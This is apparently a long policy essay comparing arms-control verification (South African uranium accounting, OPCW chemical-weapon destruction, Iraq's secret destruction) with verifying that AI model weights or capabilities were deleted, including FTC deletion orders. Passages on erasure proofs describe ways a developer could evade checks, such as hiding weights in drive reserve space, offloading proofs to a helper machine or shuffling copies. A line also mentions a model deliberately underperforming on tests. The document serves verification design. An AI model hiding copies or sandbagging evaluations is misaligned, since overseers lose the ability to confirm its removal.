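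South Africa stated in 1991 that the plant had produced about 921 kg of highly enriched uranium, but Albright estimates the total at about 990 kg. The other 70 kg or so turned up in filters, scrap and powders, or emerged from better measurements after the plant closed. At the average enrichment Albright gives for such material, it contained about 30 kg of uranium-235, over half of what went into one bomb. Nothing suggests that anyone had hidden it, so an honest owner can evidently be wrong by that much. Inspectors went on to measure small quantities in thousands of waste drums. Work on some of the waste lasted until 2012, according to Kelley (2023), the inspection team's weapons engineer, in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*.

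Some researchers were not fully satisfied. Cochran pointed out in 1994 that better measurements of the tails could widen the gap as easily as close it, and that only South Africa knew whether the missing uranium was in the tails or hidden. He urged the United States or the IAEA to accept South Africa's offer to measure them. In *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (2004), Cirincione objected that the country had never published its exact inventory, so outsiders had to trust the IAEA's calculations. Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) reported that the enrichment level of the remaining stock was still classified.

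Inspectors' access also had limits. Kelley writes that the two sides had agreed in advance that inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers, because disclosure could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. The AEC also withheld the shipping documents for its imported uranium. Those documents matter for the balance because imports are one of its inputs, and a plant fed with partly enriched uranium can make more bomb material. Inspectors tested samples for signs of such feed and found none.

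Cochran was right that the balance alone could not settle the question, but he used public figures and had not seen the thousands of operating records the IAEA held. Kelley, who had seen the programme from the inside, concludes that South Africa's declarations about its weapons work proved true as far as anyone could determine. South Africa's openness made much of this checking possible. In Iraq, where the government had destroyed weapons in secret and was uncooperative for years, inspectors could never fully reconcile similar accounts.

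### What an AI developer would have to declare

A developer who claims to have deleted a model, or removed a capability from one, would need to give inspectors a comparable baseline. It would have to cover more than the model on sale:

- **Every copy of the weights.** The developer should give the location of each copy, who can read it, and whether it is in use or in a backup. Compressed copies count, as do copies held by cloud companies and customers. As with chemical weapons, the list should include past transfers, so that inspectors can check it against the recipients' records.
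- **Versions saved during training.** A version saved near the end of training may have nearly all the finished model's abilities.
- **Descendants.** Some are fine-tuned from the original weights. Others come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model can pick up a capability without containing any of the original's weights, so comparing files won't reveal the relationship, and inspectors would need records of whose outputs went into its training.
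- **Training data.** Inspectors need to know what dangerous material the model saw, both to see what has to be removed and to leave it out of the never-trained comparison model.
- **Results of capability tests from before the removal.** These should include failed attempts, the exact questions, and any tools or extra training the testers used. A score of 40% means little if nobody knows how hard the testers tried.

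A developer that wanted to keep a dangerous capability would gain by understating this baseline, just as South Africa could have kept a bomb by understating its production. Nobody will ask the developer to delete a descendant model that the declaration leaves out, or check whether it has removed a skill that the early tests missed.

### Why files have no material balance

The uranium balance worked in South Africa because taking 48 kg of uranium-235 for a secret bomb would have left the stock 48 kg short, and inspectors with good enough measurements would have noticed.

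Copying a file, by contrast, uses up none of the original, so "made" in the balance equation can be any number. When the company in the earlier example erases its forty declared copies, the account balances at zero whether or not a forty-first exists. More precise measurement doesn't help, because there is no fixed total to check the copies against.

Computation is different, because a chip can't spend the same hour at full load on two jobs. Inspectors who know how many chips a company has can therefore draw up a balance of chip time:

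unaccounted for = chip-hours available − declared training − serving customers − other declared work − idle time

If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, it has 24 million chip-hours to account for, and a training run of 10 million chip-hours would be very hard to leave out. Inspectors could use the balance to establish how many large models the company has trained on those chips, and then ask what happened to the weights of each. Electricity bills would provide a separate check, as they did for the enrichment plant.

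A balance of computation can miss small jobs. If the meters are accurate to 2%, 480,000 chip-hours could fall within the margin of error and go unnoticed. Teaching the weapons chemistry skill in the earlier example took 4,000 chip-hours, so the company could do it 120 times without creating a visible gap. As with the South African tails, a small error in a very large quantity can hide a small quantity that matters a great deal. The balance also can't reveal extra copies, because copying a file takes almost no computation, and it covers only the chips that inspectors know about.

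Inspectors can count copies directly if the developer keeps the weights in a system that records every time someone reads or exports them. They can then compare the number of exports with the number of erasures and ask the developer to explain any difference. The log misses copies made outside that system, such as those on a stolen disk or those made by an administrator who bypasses the controls. It must also start when training does, because a log that begins on the day the developer promises to delete the model misses all the earlier copies. South Africa's plant managers happened to keep fifteen years of paper records, but a developer would have to set up this kind of log deliberately.

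### Keeping the dangerous version for comparison

Evidence about a weapon can also help someone rebuild it. In South Africa, the logbooks and drawings that let inspectors match parts to bombs were also instructions for making bombs. The IAEA recommended that the authorities keep the archive for three months, in case questions came up, and then destroy it. Inspectors recall following trucks full of paper into the desert and watching it burn. By then, officials had already destroyed most of the classified documents. De Klerk gave the order on 17 March 1993, and they finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament about the programme. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is not to destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analysed.

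The dilemma is harder to resolve when a model has lost a capability, because the best evidence of what the model could do before is the unaltered version, which still has the capability.

Inspectors need the original model mainly to check that their tests work. Suppose the altered model scores 27% on a multiple-choice test of weapons chemistry, where guessing would give 25%. If the original scores 80%, the test can detect the skill and the drop is meaningful. If the original scores 28%, the test can't detect the skill even in a model that has it, so the altered model's low score is worthless as evidence. Inspectors can calculate *R*, the ratio of relearning costs, without the original, but they would still want it to check that their questions can detect the capability.

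One option is to test the original model thoroughly, record the results and erase it before or soon after the removal. This keeps the dangerous version in existence for the shortest time, but the baseline is limited by the testers' skill at the time. If someone later invents a better way of drawing out hidden abilities, inspectors can try it on the altered model but can't find out what it would have revealed in the original. They also have to be sure that the model they tested was the real one and was not deliberately underperforming, because they can't test it again after it is erased. Saved transcripts help a little, though for some capabilities the transcripts would themselves be dangerous.

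The alternative is sealed custody. The developer encrypts the original, hands it to a third party and erases its own copies. The decryption key is split between, say, the developer, the inspectorate and a government, so that none can open the file alone. Inspectors run new tests on isolated machines as methods improve. Until the custodian erases the file, however, the capability is only blocked. A thief who got both the file and the key would have the complete model, and a court or a security agency may demand access. The custodian also needs enough hardware to run the model, so it could use the model itself. Accounting for the known copies would not reveal an extra one made during the transfer to the custodian.

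Custody can also fail when the custodian loses records. Kelley writes that the IAEA mislaid its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa in the late 1990s, and that when some of them turned up in 2008, someone shredded them. Custody tends to last a long time, too. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) describes South Africa's remaining highly enriched uranium as held in a vault under 24-hour IAEA surveillance, decades after the last bomb was dismantled.

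If a capability could kill large numbers of people, it seems better to test first and then erase the original, even though later inspectors will have less to work with. Custody makes more sense when the removal method is new and the possible harm is limited. The parties should then set the erasure date before the file enters custody, as the IAEA did with its three-month period, because afterwards someone will always want to run another test.

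## Watching chemical weapons and AI model files being destroyed

Once inspectors have a baseline, the most direct way to check destruction is to be there when it happens. At a chemical weapons plant, they have to confirm what the weapons are, how many there are, and that the plant has destroyed them. Checking what is in the weapons matters as much as seeing them burn, because an owner could fill 1,000 shells with antifreeze, let inspectors watch every one go into the furnace, and still have all its nerve agent.

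### One shell's route through a destruction plant

Paragraphs 41 to 70 of Part IV(A) of the treaty's annex, which the OPCW publishes in full, cover what inspectors may do at each stage as an artillery shell of sarin moves from a declared bunker to the scrap heap.

While the shell is in storage, the inspectors try to make sure that nobody takes it away unnoticed. They install instruments at the site and visit on dates the OPCW chooses so that the owner can't predict them. The owner normally gets 48 hours' notice. When the team arrives, the owner must hand over a list of the storage buildings and the number of weapons of each type in each. The inspectors can then count everything, or only the buildings or types they pick, and they can examine any munition or container.

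They can also mark the shell for later sampling by attaching a unique tag that shows any attempt to remove or alter it. Someone can then take the sample at the bunker or the destruction plant, as long as they do so before destruction operations end. Until then, the owner can't swap the shell without disturbing the tag. Waiting is sensible because many plants have to drain the shell anyway and have the equipment to do it safely.

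At least 270 days before the destruction plant starts up, the OPCW sends the state a draft inspection plan. Its staff make a first visit at least 240 days before startup, and the Executive Council reviews the agreed plan. At least 60 days before startup, inspectors get access to supervise the installation of their monitoring equipment, test it and carry out a final engineering review. By then the state has also supplied the plant's piping drawings, flow rates, temperatures and operating manuals. Without studying the drawings, inspectors might miss a pipe that carried chemical agent out of the building.

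At least four hours before the shell is shipped, the owner must notify the team leader at the plant in writing. The notice gives the bunker, the expected departure and arrival times, the means of transport, the types and quantities of items on board, and whether any are tagged. Inspectors at the plant check and count the delivery before anything goes into the process. If a shell left the bunker and did not arrive, they would know the same day. They can also tag more shells in the plant's holding area, and again the owner can't foresee which ones they will choose.

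Inspectors have access to the plant the whole time it is destroying weapons. They monitor the deliveries, the holding area, the type and quantity of weapons going in, the destruction process, and what comes out, both in person and through their instruments. They may use the plant's own operating data if they can authenticate it. They can go anywhere in the plant, monitor the analysis of samples and ask for samples from any container.

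The shell leaves the plant as chemical residue and scrap metal. Inspectors check both, because a state could otherwise drain the sarin and keep it before scrapping the shell, or destroy the sarin and keep the shell body for refilling. They confirm that the end product is no longer agent and that the metal parts have been mutilated. At the end of each active phase, they count what remains in storage, and the OPCW then confirms or disputes the state's figure for what it destroyed. Once the bunker is empty, the OPCW confirms this and removes its instruments.

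### Identifying what is in the shell

A guide from the OPCW's laboratory describes how inspectors test whether a liquid is sarin. They take about 2.5 millilitres if they suspect a warfare agent, dilute it on the spot because it is so toxic, and divide the sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one as a reference. The inspectors analyse two on site and set the other five aside in case anyone disputes the result.

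Their main instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph vaporises the sample, and a stream of gas carries it down a long, thin tube. Different compounds travel at different speeds, so they come out separately. The mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into electrically charged fragments and records their masses. Together, the travel time and fragment pattern identify most compounds about as well as a fingerprint identifies a person. Software compares them with a database that held entries for more than 5,000 compounds in 2014, when the guide appeared.

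The instrument can usually detect a compound at a concentration of about one part per million, so a tonne of waste that tests clean could still contain up to about a gram of agent. The parties therefore need to decide in advance how much residue counts as none, just as they need to decide what the treaty's word "essentially" means.

A match can also be wrong, because impurities from an industrial process sometimes resemble a listed chemical. A false alarm about nerve agent has diplomatic consequences. If the team leader recommends off-site analysis to the OPCW's Director-General, samples go to at least two independent laboratories, which have to pass proficiency tests every year. Inspectors can also miss an agent that isn't in the database. That is a bigger worry in a search for unknown weapons than at a destruction plant, where the owner has already named the chemical and inspectors only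 have to confirm it.

Inspectors also have quicker methods that identify chemicals by how they absorb or scatter light. At Marchwood, a military port in England, they used one of these to check the liquid left after the crew of the American ship Cape Ray broke down chemical weapons with water. The weapons were already gone, so the inspectors were verifying the end product.

### How many shells to sample

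Inspectors can count every shell, but analysing the contents of every one would take far too long. Suppose an owner with 10,000 sarin shells hides 100 of them and substitutes 100 identical shells full of water. The count still comes to 10,000, so inspectors have to pick at least one of the water-filled shells for analysis to expose the swap.

If they choose at random, the first shell has a 9,900 in 10,000 chance of being genuine. If it is, 9,899 of the remaining 9,999 are genuine, and so on. For *n* shells, the chance of missing every dummy is:

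(9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × (9,898 / 9,998) × … , with *n* fractions in all

After 294 fractions the product falls just below 5%, so 294 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. The number needed rises steeply as the swap gets smaller:

| Shells swapped out of 10,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
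| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of shells that the owner has swapped, and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 1,000 of 100,000 shells are dummies, again 1%, inspectors need 298 checks, only four more than for a stock a tenth of the size.

At 3 kg of sarin per shell, 100 missing shells hold 300 kg. Sampling therefore takes little effort to catch a diversion large enough to matter in a war, but it is very unlikely to catch the theft of a single shell. An owner that expects 294 checks can reduce its chance of being caught to about 26% by swapping only ten shells. Inspectors should set the sample size according to the smallest diversion they must detect, which is Nitze's standard again, and should not tell the owner the sample size in advance.

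The calculation assumes that the analysis never mistakes water for sarin and that the shells are chosen truly at random. The second assumption is easier to break. If inspectors always sample the shells nearest the bunker door, the owner will put genuine ones there. It therefore matters that the treaty lets inspectors choose the shells and gives them tags to protect the selection afterwards.

### Twenty-six years of destruction

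The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapon on 7 July 2023 at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky. By then, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *Destruction Obligations*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), reports that eight states had declared these stocks and that 70,493 tonnes belonged to the most dangerous category. It also lists 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction plants and 236,150 inspector-days.

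That is a little over three inspector-days per tonne on average. The effort per tonne was probably much higher towards the end. In 2018, the OPCW (2019) verified the destruction of 248 tonnes, all at three American plants, and spent 3,739 inspector-days on work other than industry inspections. If most of that time went to the plants, each tonne took up to 15 inspector-days. Continuous monitoring takes so many inspector-days because inspectors have to be there whether the plant is running fast or slowly.

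The work also ran very late. The text that FAS reproduces required each founding member to destroy 1% of its most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. Member states could extend the final deadline to at most fifteen years, which meant 2012. Uzumcu (2024), who became head of the OPCW in 2010, recalls that there was "no legal basis" for going further. After long and sometimes fierce debates, the members let the main possessors continue destroying their weapons past 2012 in return for some extra transparency.

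Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017). The American deadline moved several times, according to Nayan's *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* (2023). Israel National News, citing the US Defense Department, gives the final deadline as 30 September 2023. The United States finished twelve weeks before that date, which was eleven years after the treaty's deadline.

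Missing a deadline is different from hiding weapons. Inspections of a declared bunker continue until the last weapon has left it, so the American stock remained blocked from use and visible to inspectors during those eleven years. Destruction was harder and more expensive than expected, and the Indian authority attributes much of this to the need to protect people and the environment. Incinerating nerve agent safely near a town requires a specialised plant and permits that take years to obtain.

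### Erasing a model in front of an inspector

Erasing a model costs almost nothing and causes no pollution, so nearly all the work is verification. Many of the steps in destroying a chemical shell have a counterpart in destroying model files.

Before the erasure, inspectors need to confirm that the file is the model it is supposed to be. A developer could present a file with the right name and size that contained a weaker model or random numbers, much like a shell filled with water. Inspectors can test for this by running the model and comparing its scores with the baseline. They can also compute a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. If forty files have the same hash, they are identical for all practical purposes and inspectors need to test only one. Chemical inspectors have no equivalent shortcut, since analysing one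 shell tells them little about the next. Compressed copies and fine-tuned versions of the model have different hashes, though, so each would need its own test.

Deleting a file in the ordinary way is more like burying a drum of chemical agent than burning the agent. The computer usually removes only its record of where the file was, and the contents stay on the disk until something else overwrites them. The inspector also has to rely on a computer that the developer controls to find out what is on the disk, and its software can report that the disk is empty when it isn't.

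*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to verify that a device's memory has been erased without relying on the device's own report. The verifier sends the device as much random data as it can hold, then asks for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit correctly must have used its entire memory to store the data, overwriting whatever was there before.

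Sending everything back takes a long time, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device returns only a short digest of the data. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because a cheating device could update the hash as each piece of data arrived, discard the piece, and finish with the right answer and its old contents intact. Their digest therefore requires a secret key, which is the last stretch of the random data and at least 128 bits long. The device can't begin the calculation until the whole key has arrived, and by then it can't recover any data it has discarded.

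They tried this on a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the digest took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method. AI servers have far more memory but also far faster connections. A server with 100 terabytes of storage that can write 5 gigabytes a second would fill up in about five and a half hours.

To save computing time, the verifier can ask for a digest of randomly chosen blocks of memory instead of all of it. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for the shells. Perito and Tsudik's example has 5,120 blocks, of which 1% hold something they shouldn't. Under their formula, checking 512 blocks gives about a 99.4% chance of detection (the paper prints 99.94%, which looks like a slip).

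This kind of sampling works much better for models than for shells. One sarin shell out of 10,000 is still a weapon, but 1% of a model's weights is useless on its own, so a developer who wants to keep a model has to keep nearly all of it. A one-terabyte model takes up 1% of a 100-terabyte server, and about 300 random checks would probably find it. If the developer compressed it to a quarter of its size, about 1,200 checks would be needed. Even in a data centre with 100,000 terabytes of storage, roughly 300,000 checks would give a 95% chance of finding the uncompressed model, and computers could run them quickly.

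### What the proof assumes

Perito and Tsudik assume that the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. These assumptions are reasonable for a small sensor but harder to satisfy in a data centre.

The first difficulty is knowing how much memory there is. Solid-state drives keep some of their capacity in reserve to replace worn-out cells, and the computer can't normally read or write that part. If a 30-terabyte drive held back 7%, its reserve would be about two terabytes, enough for a large model. An owner would need modified drive software to hide anything there, but a large AI developer could probably manage that.

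Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can easily defeat most memory-erasure tests by passing the work to another machine. The second machine stores the random data meant to overwrite the first machine's memory and supplies the answers, so the first keeps its old contents. The usual remedy is to isolate the device by jamming its radio or putting it in a shielded cage. Bursuc and colleagues instead propose timing its answers. The verifier asks for random blocks in a rapid series of rounds and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device itself. They prove that this works if the second machine is far enough away.

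In a data centre, the helper may be in the next rack and can return data from its working memory faster than a local disk can. Timing the responses is then little use, so inspectors would do better to unplug the network cables. A company also can't fill all its storage with random data while its customers' files are still there, so it has to move those files somewhere. If the storage is wiped half a building at a time, the developer can keep moving the model to the other half unless inspectors check the files being moved.

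Bursuc and colleagues also distinguish these proofs from data erasure tools, which aim to make old data unrecoverable even with advanced forensic equipment. A proof of secure erasure shows only that the random data has filled the memory. For a dangerous model, it may be simplest to use both an erasure tool and a proof, then shred the drives while the inspectors watch. Shredding also destroys the reserve capacity, and a few hundred drives cost very little compared with training a large model.

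### Why a clean disk is not enough

A successful proof shows that one memory has been erased, but it doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. A developer that had copied the weights to a disk in another building the day before would still pass the test without cheating.

Cryptographers have designed schemes in which the holder of quantum data can prove that it has given up the ability to read the data. These schemes rely on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so they don't work for AI weights, which are ordinary, copyable files.

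Encryption offers a partial way round the problem if the developer plans for it. From the start of training, the developer could store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key inside a tamper-resistant chip that never releases it. Every backup would then be useless without the chip, so inspectors could deal with all the backups, including ones they don't know about, by watching someone crush the chip. But the weights have to be decrypted whenever the model runs, and someone could copy them then. A key stored outside such a chip would be even harder to account for than a model, because a typical key is only 64 characters long and fits on a slip of paper. Inspectors would have to examine the system before the developer trained the model. Otherwise they would be relying on another claim about the past, that the key had never left the chip.

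### Court and agency orders to delete AI models

Regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models, though to protect privacy and not for security. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has done so since 2019. Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after the practice of making fraudsters hand over their profits. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the FTC first used it against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which had to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data on Facebook users.

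The best-documented case involves Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company ninety days to "delete or destroy" any models or algorithms it had developed wholly or partly with its users' facial data. Everalbum then had to swear to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. It could keep material it was legally required to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to describe what it was keeping and why, and later confirm that it had deleted it.

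The order became final on 7 May 2021. The company, by then called Paravision, filed a compliance report that its chief executive had sworn to on 5 May 2022. The report covers the deletion in one sentence, which states that the company had "timely submitted written statements to the Commission" confirming that it had deleted what the order required. It does not state how many models the company deleted or how it found and erased them. Its only exhibit is a set of forms in which staff acknowledge receiving a copy of the order.

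The report also says the technology the company sells was not trained on anything collected through Ever. As Thudi and colleagues showed, an outsider could not confirm that from the models alone.

The FTC could have looked further, since the order lets it demand more sworn reports and records within ten days, interview anyone at the company who agrees, and send in staff posing as customers. But the order did not require an independent audit, and the compliance report does not mention anyone from outside checking the deletion. Even publishing the report was a concession by the FTC. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021) describes years of requests to the agency, which until then had generally made people file a public records request to see a compliance report.

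The Everalbum report shows only that a chief executive was willing to swear that algorithms had been destroyed, though Mintz concludes that it "demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms". His oath is some evidence, because he would risk prosecution for lying and any engineer who knew about a surviving copy could expose him. It is still much weaker than the evidence that a chemical shell has been destroyed, since the treaty's inspectors would never accept a state's oath that it had burned its sarin.

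The next order had the same weakness. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, and the government alleged that they collected the children's data without parents' permission. A court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022 (FTC, 2022). The companies had to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department, and had ninety days to destroy any models built with the children's data. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the clause on proof, which again requires a written statement "sworn under penalty of perjury".

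Mintz lists later settlements that imposed the remedy on Edmodo and, in December 2023, on Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had used and any models derived from them. The complaint concerned harm from using the system, whereas earlier cases concerned how companies had obtained the data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study, finds that other enforcers and litigants around the world have since begun to invoke the remedy.

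No one accused these companies of hiding a weapon, and a sworn statement may be proportionate when the harm is to privacy. But the FTC could have obtained much better evidence with little extra effort. It could have asked for a list of every affected model with its hash, the storage logs showing who had copied each one, the names of the engineers who deleted them, and the same information from any customer who had received a copy. An outside auditor could then have compared the lists. This would not have ruled out a hidden copy, but it would have given the FTC specific statements that someone could prove false, instead of a general assurance.

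The most recent case began in 2014, when the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which some OkCupid executives had invested. The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company on 30 March 2026. The settlement did not require anyone to delete data, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that it did not set up a compliance programme either. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

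Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) cites a document, seen by Reuters, in which Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April the company separately told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had deleted any models trained on the photos and had never shared the data with third parties. It had received the photos twelve years earlier, long enough for customers to have licensed the models or for engineers to have built others from them. Clarifai did not reply when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use.

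## Checking destruction that no inspector saw

Iraq secretly destroyed many of its most important weapons in the summer of 1991. When UN inspectors left in March 2003, they were still trying to work out what Iraq had destroyed.

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared 48 missiles and no biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted that it had kept another 85 missiles, and said it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. According to UNSCOM's account, republished by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq blew up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert and melted down some other items. The government later wrote that it had kept no records because it was "not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the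 destruction to anybody". Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had also made biological weapons, which it said it had destroyed in 1991 too.

Destroying the weapons in secret broke the Council's order, even if they were all gone. It also made the inspectors' job much harder, because they could easily have counted 85 intact missiles but had to count wreckage instead.

### Working from fragments

The inspectors did best with the Scud, a missile that Iraq had bought abroad. The supplier gave them the serial numbers, and teams dug up the remains and checked them against those numbers. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reports that by 1997 the inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 operational Scuds Iraq had imported. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, also concluded that only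 two were missing.

This worked because the total came from the supplier, so Iraq could not understate it. Inspectors had no such total for weapons that Iraq had built itself. UNSCOM (1999) could find no remains of seven Iraqi-made missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed. It also could not confirm the destruction of over 500 tonnes of missile fuel, which leaves no numbered parts to dig up.

Iraq said it had filled 157 R-400 bombs with biological agents and destroyed them all at a firing range. UNSCOM verified the destruction of 24. Iraq dug up the site again in February 2003, and UNMOVIC accounted for another 104 from eight intact bombs and the tails, nose cones and base plates of others. That left 29 unaccounted for when the inspectors had to leave.

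Laboratories tested bomb and warhead fragments for traces of their contents. They found DNA from the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism, and soil from Iraq's main biological weapons plant contained raised levels of anthrax spores. These results confirmed which agents Iraq had made, but couldn't show how much it had made or whether it had destroyed everything.

Inspectors had already seen some of the biological bomb fragments in 1992. Iraq told them the pieces came from chemical weapons, and nobody took samples until Iraq admitted otherwise more than three years later. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* recommends sampling routinely from the start, before anyone has a particular suspicion, and keeping the samples in case better tests are developed.

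Sampling could also start new arguments. In 1998 one laboratory found breakdown products of VX, a nerve agent, on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq said had never held any chemical agent. Iraq disputed the result. Three laboratories then tested other fragments, and all three found traces of a decontamination chemical. Only one found a chemical that might have come from the breakdown of a nerve agent, though not necessarily VX. UNMOVIC later required at least two laboratories to analyse every sample, and gave Iraq part of each sample.

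Inspectors also traced Iraq's purchases. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, than it could explain. Under pressure over those imports, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk.

### Planted fragments and changing stories

After the admission of March 1992, Iraq planted fragments at some destruction sites and moved or removed other fragments. Wreckage at a site therefore couldn't prove that Iraq had destroyed those weapons there, or at the time it claimed.

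Old aerial photographs exposed some of the false accounts. Iraq produced a document to show that 15 special warheads, made for chemical or biological agents, had arrived at a site called Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and been destroyed there the next day. UNSCOM had a photograph of Nibai from 9 July that showed no warheads and no destruction.

Iraq also took inspectors to the spot where it said it had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991. The inspectors marked the spot with crosses visible from the air and compared it with photographs from that month, which showed that nothing had happened there in July. Iraq then changed the date to October. According to UNSCOM, Iraq had coached the people interviewed up to August 1997 to support the false date.

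Iraq also changed its account of what the biological warheads had contained. It had declared five warheads filled with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. A senior official then reversed the figures, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. The new figures contradicted three years of statements by the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads.

UNSCOM confirmed some of Iraq's other accounts. But many of the true statements came late and from people who had already lied, so inspectors needed separate evidence for each one. Iraq also repeatedly said that documents didn't exist, and then it produced them or inspectors found them.

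### What never balanced

According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 unfilled chemical munitions and 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, mainly because of the secret destruction. The figures for precursors, the chemicals from which Iraq made its agents, also had a gap of around 4,000 tons.

Iraq said it had lost the 550 mustard shells shortly after the 1991 war and that the agent inside them would have decayed anyway. Inspectors then found a dozen other mustard shells at an old storage site. The agent in them was still 94% to 97% pure after seven years, so the missing shells would have been usable if they still existed.

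Records of wartime use were an even bigger problem for the accounts. Iraq said it had filled about 130,000 chemical munitions and fired or dropped over 101,000 of them, mostly in its war with Iran. In July 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document away from the chief inspector. If the document was right, Iraq could have had about 6,000 more bombs in 1991 than anyone had counted, over ten times the number of missing mustard shells.

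After the invasion, neither the Iraq Survey Group nor the coalition forces found stockpiles of chemical munitions or agents. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had apparently declared the vast majority of what it still had in 1991 and had destroyed it under international supervision. The fate of the 550 shells remained unclear. One former official suggested Iraq had kept about 500 of them, while others insisted it had destroyed them. Some chemical shells had the same markings as ordinary ones, so Iraq's army may have mixed the two and lost track of the chemical shells.

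### From "unaccounted for" to "still held"

"Unaccounted for" means inspectors do not know what happened to something. Supporters of the invasion often took it to mean that Iraq still had the weapons. UNSCOM had come close to inferring this in 1999, when it wrote that a failure to resolve its priority questions "would point to more ominous explanations" for other gaps in Iraq's declarations.

A gap in the accounts is evidence of a hidden stock only if a hidden stock makes a gap more likely. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a country has kept weapons, and that if it has, there will certainly be a gap. If honest countries keep good records and show a gap only 5% of the time, finding one raises the probability to 93%. But a country that destroyed its weapons in secret and kept no records might show a gap 95% of the time. In that case, finding one raises the probability only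 from 40% to 41%.

Iraq was much closer to the second case. Because it had blown up weapons without keeping records, its accounts would have had gaps whether or not it had retained any weapons. The size of the gaps mostly reflected how bad the records were.

There were still good reasons to suspect Iraq. It acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its declarations so that it could keep substantial banned weapons and capabilities. It hid a biological programme for four years. In 1997 inspectors identified another 325 pieces of chemical production equipment and 275 tons of precursors that Iraq had kept. UNSCOM had already had to withdraw favourable conclusions based on Iraq's word. Given this history, someone could reasonably have started at 70% or 80% instead of 40%.

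But those reasons come from Iraq's behaviour, and counting the gaps as further proof of a hidden stock would overstate the case. A high starting estimate must also fall after a thorough search finds nothing.

Iraq's lies in the early years also made it very hard for Iraq to be believed later. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes how they led inspectors to move from checking declarations to forensic investigation. It became almost impossible for Iraq to show that it had nothing more to disclose, and Iraqi officials came to think that inspectors would always ask for more. UNMOVIC concluded that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

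Putting the burden of proof on the inspectors would have caused a different problem, because a cheating state could have got itself declared disarmed by burning its files. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled access to the most important information.

A better rule would require the owner to keep records and make missing records a violation with its own penalty. Inspectors could then punish that violation without claiming that the weapons still exist. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, but that the refusal can also be grounds for presuming a more serious one.

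### Records an AI developer could keep

An AI developer can end up in a similar position without lying. It may have filtered chemistry papers out of its training data two years ago, or deleted an early model to free up disk space, and have no proof of it when a regulator asks.

For filtered data, the developer should have a manifest that lists every file used in training with its source and hash. It should also keep the filtering program and the hashes of the removed files. Inspectors could then rerun the filter on a sample, or search the remaining files for dangerous material the filter missed.

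The hashes need a reliable date, because a developer that computes them after the regulator contacts it can leave out files it wants to hide. One solution is a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes each file, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single short string remains. Publishing that string commits the developer to the collection's contents as of that date without revealing them. To prove later that a collection of a million files included a particular one, the developer needs to hand over only that file and about 20 of the intermediate hashes.

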